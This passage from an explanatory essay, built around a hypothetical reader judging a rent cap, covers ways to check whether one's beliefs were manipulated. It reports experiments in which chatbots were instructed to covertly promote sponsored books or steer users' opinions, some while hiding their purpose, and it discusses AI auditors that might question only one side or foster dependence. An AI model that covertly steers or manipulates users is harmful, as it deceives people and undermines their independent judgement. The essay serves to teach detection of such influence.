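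Anna can't easily run this test by herself, because she knows who supports the rent cap. If she imagined that a landlords' association had proposed it, she would only be predicting her reaction to the label, and Cohen's students were badly wrong about theirs. A better version needs a helper, who gives her several unfamiliar housing proposals with the supporters' names removed or swapped. She rates them, then rates them again a week or two later with the correct names.

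If Anna's verdicts change with the names, she has been relying on the names when she thought she was judging the details. That isn't always a mistake. A tenants' union may have noticed a loophole that she missed, and its opposition would then be evidence. Students in Cohen's first study also liked a plan more when the party supporting it seemed to be going against its usual bias, which is a sensible reason to trust someone. But if Anna can't say what she learned about the proposal from the name, she is using the name in place of a judgment she hasn't made.

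Better information may reduce a party's influence on people's beliefs. NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026) describes research by Ryan McKay and a colleague in which people relied less on party cues when they had clear information about a policy. Encouraging them to think harder made no measurable difference, much as asking people to be fair did little in a 1984 study.

### Asking an outside auditor

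People are better at spotting some influences in others than in themselves. Cohen's students denied following their own party but expected other people, especially their political opponents, to follow theirs. An outsider might therefore see an influence that Anna can't. But in the experiments on choosing homes and films, observers were worse than the choosers at working out which features had mattered. So an auditor should examine Anna's diary, viewing history and saved chatbot conversation rather than guess at her thoughts or rely on her account of them.

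Her friend is a poor choice because he is one of the influences she wants to check. An opponent, such as a campaigner for rent caps, would quickly point out the studies missing from her feed and the weakest steps in her argument. But he would leave out whatever hurt his own case, so she should ask him for evidence and objections and make the final judgment herself.

An AI system has more patience than either of them. Li and colleagues, who worked at Google DeepMind, tested one in the experiment mentioned earlier. Each of 1,173 Americans read about one of three policies: ending federal funding for public broadcasting, work requirements for Medicaid, or live facial recognition by police. They rated the policy and then spent seven minutes on one of three activities:

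- talking to a chatbot that asked questions about their view
- writing answers to similar questions alone
- watching the unrelated video

The researchers instructed the chatbot to stay neutral, keep its replies to two or three sentences, and help participants separate what they knew from what they assumed. The chatbot also asked participants to consider how opponents might reason. If they wanted a fact, it told them to look it up. Participants then rated the policy again and discussed it in groups of three.

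| | Chatbot | Writing alone | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed their rating during the activity | 30.1% | 23.0% | 17.4% |
| Switched between for, against and neutral | 13.8% | 7.4% | 6.4% |
| Average change by the end of the discussion, on a seven-point scale | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.79 |

People who had talked to the chatbot reported understanding the other side's reasons slightly better, and their groups had better discussions. About 62% of those groups scored above the median group in the video condition. However, the language model that scored the discussions had also run the chatbot, so its scores may have been biased towards the kind of argument the chatbot encouraged. The researchers compared its scores with another model's and checked a sample by hand.

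If 17.4% of people would have changed their ratings without talking to the chatbot, they account for about 58% of the 30.1% who changed them after talking to it (17.4 ÷ 30.1). The rest presumably changed their ratings because of the conversation, but these figures don't show whether they had thought more carefully or the chatbot had steered them.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that a change of opinion after AI-guided reflection could come from weighing other perspectives or from "undesirable AI steering", and the two can look alike in the data. The researchers find it reassuring that by the end, people in all three conditions had changed by about the same amount, and that the direction of change didn't differ between conditions. This is decent evidence that the chatbot wasn't pushing everyone toward one side of a policy. It is weaker evidence about the seven minutes of reflection, because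 everyone then took part in a group discussion, which could have hidden earlier differences.

Measuring the average direction in which people's views change would also miss a chatbot that nudged each person away from what she already thought. Asking people to imagine their opponents' reasoning does this to some extent. That may well be good for them, but the chatbot's designer chose which assumptions to question, and someone else could write a chatbot that questioned only one side's assumptions. A person using that second chatbot would have the same experience of working things out for herself.

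Anna could test an AI auditor by giving it two versions of her reasons in separate conversations. One would present them as the view of someone who opposes the cap, and the other would reverse the arguments and present them as the view of someone who supports it. If the auditor probed one version hard and complimented the other, she should discount its advice. She should also save the conversation and note which of her assumptions it questioned. It would be better to use a different system from the one that first explained rent control to her, since that one may have manipulated her, though two chatbots may share blind spots.

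In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) propose more general conditions for trusting an AI system as a source of knowledge. The system should be demonstrably competent and respect evidence in how it behaves, and people should be able to show when it is wrong. They also warn that people who depend on such systems could lose the ability to judge for themselves. Their argument is conceptual, but it supports preferring auditors that ask questions and point to documents over ones that deliver verdicts. Anna can read twelve studies that an auditor tells her are missing, but she has no way to check its claim that her opinion is 60% the work of her feed.

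### Choosing a method

Anna can keep records, trace claims, consider the opposite and explain the policy on her own. She can also change what she reads without help, but the result will be hard to interpret. Swapping labels works properly only with a helper, and an outside audit has to be done by someone else. If she had only one evening, she would probably learn most by tracing her claims, which can supply evidence she lacks, and then considering the opposite, which can correct how she weighs that evidence.

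| Method | Question it tests | A telling result for Anna | What remains open | Can she do it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dated records | Origin | Her rating fell sharply before she first asked the chatbot | Which of the other influences caused the fall | Yes, if she starts early enough |
| Changing what she sees | Origin | Her rating moves a long way when she adds an opposing source | Which source selects more fairly | Yes, but only large effects will show |
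| Tracing claims | Origin | Her friend's figure is wrong, or her feed left out twelve studies | How far the error or gap had moved her | Yes |
| Considering the opposite | Merit | She would have dismissed the same study if it had favoured the cap | How much to adjust, and what evidence she hasn't seen | Yes |
| Explaining the policy | Merit | She can't say what happens after landlords sell | Whether the cap would work | Yes |
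| Swapping labels | Merit | Her verdict changes with the name of the supporter | Whether the name was useful evidence | Only in a weak form |
| Outside auditor | Either | The auditor finds an omission or double standard that she can confirm | Whether the auditor is steering her | No |

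## How much does a clean self-audit prove?

Suppose Anna works through her checks and finds nothing wrong. She noticed no steering when she talked to the chatbot, and the claims she traced were accurate. How much this should reassure her depends on how likely she would be to get the same results if something had steered her.

A check can miss a real influence or raise a false alarm. The likelihood ratio, used earlier to weigh the studies of repairs, accounts for both errors. Here it is the probability of a result if the suspicion is true divided by its probability if the suspicion is false.

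### Noticing nothing

The simplest check is to ask oneself whether the system seemed biased. The e-book experiment, in which some chatbots were told to promote randomly chosen books, shows both how often this check misses steering and how often it raises a false alarm. Salvi and colleagues found that 22.3% of readers who used the persuasive chatbot reported bias, compared with 11.7% of those who used the search engine. The search engine put sponsored books at the top of the page, but its users picked them little more often than chance would predict, so they can stand in for people who weren't steered.

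Take a reader who thinks there is an even chance that the shop's chatbot was trying to steer her. Her odds are 1 to 1, so the likelihood ratio gives her new odds directly:

Noticing bias: 0.223 ÷ 0.117 ≈ 1.9, or a probability of about 66%

Noticing nothing: 0.777 ÷ 0.883 ≈ 0.88, or a probability of about 47%

Noticing nothing has lowered the probability by only three percentage points. The same calculation for the other persuasive chatbots gives:

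| Type of chatbot she suspects | Probability if she notices bias | Probability if she notices nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasive | 66% | 47% |
| Persuasive and hiding its purpose | 56% | 49% |
| Persuasive, with a warning and labels | 77% | 40% |

A self-audit is almost useless for detecting a chatbot that hides its purpose, which is the kind most important to detect. The results for the ordinary persuasive chatbot change by no more than two points if it is compared with the neutral chatbot instead of the search engine.

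The check would have to catch about 90% of steered readers, with the same rate of false alarms, for a clean result to lower an even chance of having been steered to 10%. In the experiment, it caught 22%. A clean result also does little to change a strong suspicion. If the reader started at 90% because she knew the shop sold promotion through its chatbot, noticing nothing would lower her estimate only to 89%.

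These figures concern whether the chatbot tried to steer her. Whether it succeeded is a separate question, since many readers would have picked a sponsored book anyway.

A specific suspicion can be much better evidence than a general one. The chance that a reader reported bias and that a book picked at random from those she named was really sponsored was 17.9% with the persuasive chatbot and 2.9% with the search engine. If she wrote down which book she suspected and later found it on the shop's list of sponsored books, the match would favour active persuasion over mere placement by about 6 to 1, which would raise her probability of active persuasion from 50% to 86%.

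Anna has no comparable figures for most of her other checks. The experiments on considering the opposite and explaining a policy measured how people's answers changed, but didn't test how many people could detect a planted influence. Those checks may be far more sensitive than a feeling of having been steered, but she can't calculate how much evidence a clean result from them provides.

### Drift in one person's records

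Dated ratings also have error rates, though they look more objective. We assume that when nothing has influenced people's ratings, the changes between two dates have an SD of 15 points. That is close to the 14 points implied by our earlier assumption that each rating varies by 10.

The experiment in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* can't supply a measured figure because everyone in it talked to a persuasive chatbot, but its data suggest that 15 is not unreasonably high. Its attitude score averaged three questions and had a reliability of 0.90, meaning that roughly a tenth of the variation in scores came from inconsistency among the answers. If all of that was random error, each score would be off by about 8 points, and the difference between two scores by about 11, even if both came from the same day. A single rating like Anna's would be noisier.

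Without any disclosure, the chatbot in that experiment moved people by an average of 12.6 points. For someone nobody has influenced, a change that large is 12.6 ÷ 15 = 0.84 standard deviations. If drift follows a bell curve, about 200 of every 1,000 people who never discussed rent caps with anyone would move at least that far against the caps, and another 200 would move at least that far in favour. Many of them could probably think of something that had changed their minds.

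Smaller influences are even harder to see. Gauthier and colleagues found that turning on X's algorithm moved attitudes by about 0.12 SD, or 3 points on a scale like Anna's. Kalla's eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved them by 0.034 SD, or less than 1 point. The table again starts from a 50% chance of influence and assumes that each influence moves everyone by the same amount.

| Influence | Average shift | Affected people whose ratings move its way | Probability of influence if Anna's rating moves its way | Probability if her rating moves the other way |
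|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive chatbot | 12.6 points | 80% | 62% | 29% |
| X's algorithm | 3 points | 58% | 54% | 46% |
| Hidden persuasion | 0.9 points | 52% | 51% | 49% |

Half of unaffected people would also move in the influence's direction, so a clean self-audit is some evidence against influence by a strong chatbot but almost none against hidden persuasion. The size of a change is more informative than its direction, but a small influence rarely produces a large change.

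Experiments can detect effects of this size because drift largely cancels out across a group. With 5,000 people in each of two groups, the difference between the groups' average changes would vary by chance with an SD of only:

15 × √(2 ÷ 5,000) = 0.3 points

An effect of 0.9 points would usually stand out. Anna would need about 38 years to detect it by alternating weeks with and without the influence, as described earlier.

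*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a real example of an influence this small. The researchers used a browser extension to change which posts people saw on Facebook, X and Reddit for up to six months around the 2024 US presidential election. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to their normal feeds or to one of five alternatives, with changes such as promoting posts that showed curiosity or compassion, or adding news from a range of credible sources. Taken together, the alternatives reduced an index of hostility between parties by about 0.03 SD. The gap between how warmly people felt toward their own party and toward the other one shrank by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale.

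No participant could have found a change that small in her own diary. Yet the same gap has grown by about 0.6 points a year on average in the US over the past few decades, so the new feeds reversed about two and a half years of growth among the people who used them. The result is not certain, because it only just met the usual standard for ruling out chance, and Stray and colleagues tested ten main outcomes, which made a chance finding more likely.

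So Anna's diary and the diaries of nearly everyone she knows could show no sign of manipulation even while a feed was changing what they all believed.

### Standards that came with the belief

Better records would reduce these errors, but they would not help if whatever gave Anna her opinion also gave her the standards she uses to check it.

Suppose a website that a woman trusted taught her to judge housing policies only by how many flats they leave on the market, long before she read about rent caps. She now checks her opposition to a cap by considering the opposite, as carefully as anyone could. She asks whether she would have accepted each study of supply if it had favoured the cap, and finds that she would. Studies of poorer tenants who had to move don't affect her view, because they are irrelevant by her standard. She passes the test because she treats both sides evenly. More studies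 wouldn't expose the problem, since she would judge them by the same standard.

William Alston called the general problem epistemic circularity. His main example was sense perception. Someone can test her eyesight by reading a distant sign and then walking up to it, but she has to use her senses again to find out what the sign says. She has to trust her senses to accept the premises of her argument that they are reliable, but the argument isn't circular in the ordinary way because none of the premises states that conclusion. Alston thought that such an argument could still justify its conclusion if her senses were reliable. But a fortune teller could defend a crystal ball in the same way, by looking into it to confirm that its earlier visions were correct.

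Truetemp's upgraded devices give him both beliefs about the temperature and support for those beliefs, which puts him in the fortune teller's position. He can check that his beliefs agree with his reasons, but they would agree whether or not the devices were accurate. Passing the check therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change his confidence.

### When an explanation feels clear

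An audit also has to stop somewhere, since nobody has time to investigate every question fully. People often keep thinking while they are confused and stop when the matter seems clear. Nguyen (2021) argues in *The Seductions of Clarity* that manipulators can exploit this habit by producing a feeling of clarity without real understanding, which can get people to stop before they find the flaws.

The feeling of understanding can be imitated because understanding has recognisable effects. A person who understands something can sort new cases quickly, see how facts connect, produce explanations and pass them on. A manipulator can design a system of ideas that makes all of this feel easy. Unlike an honest theorist, the manipulator doesn't have to fit the ideas to the facts, which are often messy, and can choose whatever feels most satisfying. Nguyen cites flat-earth believers who told CNN that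 their theory made them feel empowered and made the universe seem "more manageable".

The proposal draws on research into processing fluency, which Schwengerer also used. Nguyen calls the larger claim, that a full sense of understanding ends inquiry, a plausible hypothesis that needs more testing.

Rolf Reber and Christian Unkelbach, whom Nguyen discusses, calculated that relying on ease works well when people encounter more true claims than false ones, and people can change the habit if they find that it misleads them. How soon they find out depends on the subject. An engineer with a bad theory of bridges learns of her mistake when the bridge falls down, but Anna may wait years to see what a rent cap does, and even then interest rates or new building could explain the result.

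Numbers can produce the same feeling. Nguyen's other main example is institutions' use of simple scores, such as grades and citation counts. These scores are easy to compare, combine and report, so people may use them without asking whether they measure what matters. If Anna writes "47%" in her diary as part of a self-audit, she may likewise feel she has settled something, although the figure is based on an arbitrary starting point of 50% and an experiment about e-books.

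Nguyen recommends learning to distrust ideas that are too easy to accept, much as people have learned to be wary of snacks that taste a little too good. This is a sensible reason to look again at an idea, but as a test of truth it has a high rate of false alarms, because good explanations also feel clear and make sense of many facts. If true and manipulative explanations felt equally clear, the feeling of clarity would be no evidence either way. A manipulator can also use obscurity, for instance by calling a doctrine so deep that only its teachers understand it.

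Anna can test the explanation harder by asking which outcomes it couldn't explain. If the story about landlords selling explains rising, falling and stable rents equally well, it seems clear because it would fit any outcome. But if it predicts that more landlords will sell in cities with a cap than in similar cities without one, she can look for figures that would count against it.

### Critics explained in advance

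An outside auditor might help Anna catch what she can't catch alone, if she can take the auditor's findings seriously. Nguyen distinguishes epistemic bubbles from echo chambers, which people often confuse. In a bubble, a person doesn't hear the other side, while in an echo chamber she hears it but has learned not to trust it. Anna's feed put her in a bubble by leaving out the studies that found no neglect, and reading them would fix the problem. In an echo chamber, she would read the same studies and conclude that tenants' groups had bought the researchers.

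Some groups go further and predict the criticism, which the philosopher Endre Begby calls evidential pre-emption. Nguyen's example is the radio host Rush Limbaugh. According to research by Kathleen Hall Jamieson and Joseph Cappella, Limbaugh explained disagreement as the work of organised, hostile forces. If a host predicts that the liberal media will accuse him of falsifying information, and they do, his listeners may trust him more because his prediction came true.

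Likelihood ratios show how this disarms an audit. Suppose a listener starts out believing that journalists would dispute 90% of the host's false claims and 20% of the true ones. A dispute is then good evidence that a claim is false:

0.90 ÷ 0.20 = 4.5

The host persuades her that journalists are corrupt and would dispute 90% of the true claims as well. The ratio falls to 0.90 ÷ 0.90 = 1, so no number of disputes gives her a reason to change her mind. Given what she believes about journalists, she is reasoning correctly. If she also trusts the host more for having predicted the disputes, she is making a mistake, because a liar could also predict that his critics would object.

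Before showing her reasons to an auditor, Anna could therefore write down what finding would change her mind. If she can't think of any, or would accept one only from people who already agree with her, a clean result proves very little. She should next check her beliefs about other people's honesty, because those are then the problem.

### Starting again

In a 2020 paper on echo chambers, Nguyen proposed a drastic way out. A member should temporarily set aside her beliefs, above all those about whom to trust, and start again by giving every source the same initial trust. This resembles Descartes's plan to doubt everything and rebuild, except that Nguyen's member begins by trusting people, instead of accepting only what is certain. Someone who grew up in a sect heard its teachers first and judged everyone else by what those teachers had said. Starting again should remove the teachers' advantage,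 because the order in which she met her sources would no longer matter.

The plan has serious drawbacks. She would have to suspend even well-founded trust, such as her trust in her doctor. If she trusted all sources equally, she would give a con artist the same initial hearing as a national statistics office. Someone who has just given up her old loyalties may be lonely and easy to recruit. Probably no one could carry out the whole plan, since a person can't forget how she learned to tell a careful argument from a careless one. She may also be unwilling to try it without someone outside the group whom she already trusts a little.

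Anna doesn't need to go that far. She could set aside only her beliefs about who is honest on housing, and read material from a tenants' union, a landlords' association and an academic review as if she knew nothing about any of them. She would still rely on her ability to read a table or spot a contradiction. If she lived in a closed community whose teachers had trained those abilities too, this smaller restart might not be enough.

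### Checks that fail for different reasons

The argument from circularity is strongest when all of a person's checks depend on one compromised source, but most people's checks don't. A feed could distort Anna's sense of what counts as good evidence. To fool her completely, though, it would also have had to distort the messages she sent in January, the published housing figures and her neighbour's memory of their conversations, and it is hard to see how it could do all of that.

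Independent checks also become more powerful together. Suppose Anna has five checks, each as weak as noticing nothing in the e-book experiment, and each fails for its own reasons. If all five come out clean, she can multiply their likelihood ratios:

0.88⁵ ≈ 0.53

That would lower the probability from 50% to about 35%, compared with 47% after one check. But if all five checks are ways of asking herself whether she felt manipulated, the later ones add almost nothing to the first, so the probability would stay near 47%, though she might think it had fallen to 35%.

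Real checks fall somewhere in between. Anna uses the same judgment to read the housing figures and to consider the opposite, so a fault in it could affect both. She can reduce the overlap by choosing checks that depend on different things. Her opinion of landlords can affect how seriously she takes a study of repairs, but it can't much affect her answer to whether she sent a certain message on 7 February.

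Agreement between checks is more informative when they could easily have disagreed. If Anna's diary, her old messages and her friend all date her change of mind to the middle of February, they support one another, because mistaken sources would probably have given different weeks. Agreement among three articles in her feed about landlords is weaker evidence, because all three may have copied the same press release.

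### Trust that nobody can avoid

Partial independence doesn't fully answer Alston's problem, because however many checks Anna uses, she has to trust herself to carry them out and to see what they imply. The remaining reply is that everyone has to use their own reasoning to assess their reasoning, including people who have never been manipulated. Sceptics also rely on their own reasoning when they conclude that nobody should rely on theirs.

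Circularity can't explain why Anna should doubt her view of rent caps more than her view of the weather. If it were a reason to give up one belief, it would be a reason to give up all of them, including the belief that a feed had influenced her. To single out one belief for doubt, she needs evidence about that belief in particular, such as the discovery that her feed hid twelve studies. Vavova's principle also requires such evidence.

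The reply makes self-trust reasonable, but not necessarily correct. A thoroughly indoctrinated person could give the same reply and still be wrong about nearly everything that matters to her. She and Anna might feel equally entitled to their confidence. No one has a check that would prove their own mind sound without using that mind.

### Too much suspicion

Because clean results prove so little, Anna may be tempted to treat every doubt as a discovery. This would also lead her astray. Suppose that she has 1,000 conversations with chatbots, that 100 of them involve deliberate steering, and that she notices bias at the rates in the e-book experiment:

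- She notices bias in about 22 of the 100 conversations that steered her.
- She notices bias in about 105 of the 900 that didn't.

Only about 17% of her suspicions would be correct. If she rejected what she learned whenever she felt suspicious, she would throw out nearly five honest conversations for each one that had steered her, and still miss 78 of the 100. A suspicion is a better reason to check a claim than to reject it.

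People also tend to suspect whatever changed most recently. If Anna decides that she can't trust the influences that moved her to 35, she may go back to 70, as if that were her natural position. But other influences shaped her January opinion, perhaps her parents, friends who rent, or a campaign poster, and she never audited it. Returning to it would favor the earliest influences just because they came first.

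Refusing to listen to arguments has the same effect, since it preserves whatever a person already believes. In the conspiracy experiments, it would have shielded participants from both the AI that promoted false theories and the one that corrected them. Resistance to evidence is also half of what indoctrination instils, so a person who adopts it in self-defence produces part of the same result.

### Gaslighting

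Manipulation can aim to produce self-doubt. The word "gaslighting" comes from Patrick Hamilton's 1938 play *Gas Light*, in which a husband tries to convince his wife that she is losing her mind. In the evenings, when he is supposed to be out, he secretly uses the gas upstairs, which makes the lights dim. She notices, but he has taught her to distrust her senses so thoroughly that she hardly dares to believe what she sees.

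The wife's observation was good evidence, and she would have been wrong to discount it. A gaslighter could exploit research on confabulation and faulty memory while citing it accurately, because people do misremember their opinions and invent reasons. But those findings apply to everyone, including him. If two people disagree about what one of them said in January, the unreliability of human memory gives neither a reason to defer to the other.

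Anna would benefit from evidence that doesn't depend on either person's memory. Dated messages can show that she did change her mind, or that she remembers correctly and someone is lying to her, so she should keep them where nobody else can alter them. In the play, the wife regains her confidence only after a visitor sees the lights dim for himself. A friend from outside the relationship can help someone today in the same way.

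An auditor, human or artificial, can take on the husband's role without meaning to. If each session leaves Anna less willing to judge anything without the auditor's help, the audit has made her more dependent, even if she has also learned about rent caps. A good audit should leave her with documents and methods she can use alone.

### Recruiting with a warning

Manipulators can also recruit people by telling them that someone else has manipulated them. This flatters listeners by suggesting that they will join the few who see what is going on, and it explains why their families and teachers will object. It combines the two techniques Nguyen describes, since the claim of a hidden plot makes confusing events suddenly seem clear and discredits critics in advance.

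The accusation may be true, even if the accuser is unreliable. A cult's recruiter can be right that advertisers have exploited a young man's insecurities but wrong about everything he goes on to claim. DiPaolo and Simpson also note that people sometimes say "you only believe that because of your upbringing" to discredit an opponent in front of an audience, without caring whether his beliefs are rational.

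If a recruiter accuses everyone he meets of having been manipulated, his accusation is no evidence that Anna has been, because he would have made it either way. She learns something only from details that he couldn't offer to just anyone. For example, if a critic tells her that her feed left out twelve studies and gives her their titles, she can check the claim without trusting him. But if he tells her that she is brainwashed and that her doubts about him prove it, she has no way to find out that he is wrong.

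She can also ask what the person trying to persuade her wants her to do next. If the critic with the twelve studies is right, she has more to read and can still disagree with him afterwards. If the recruiter wants her to listen only to his own group, he is asking her to give up the outside checks that could expose him, and she should use them to test his claims before giving up anything.
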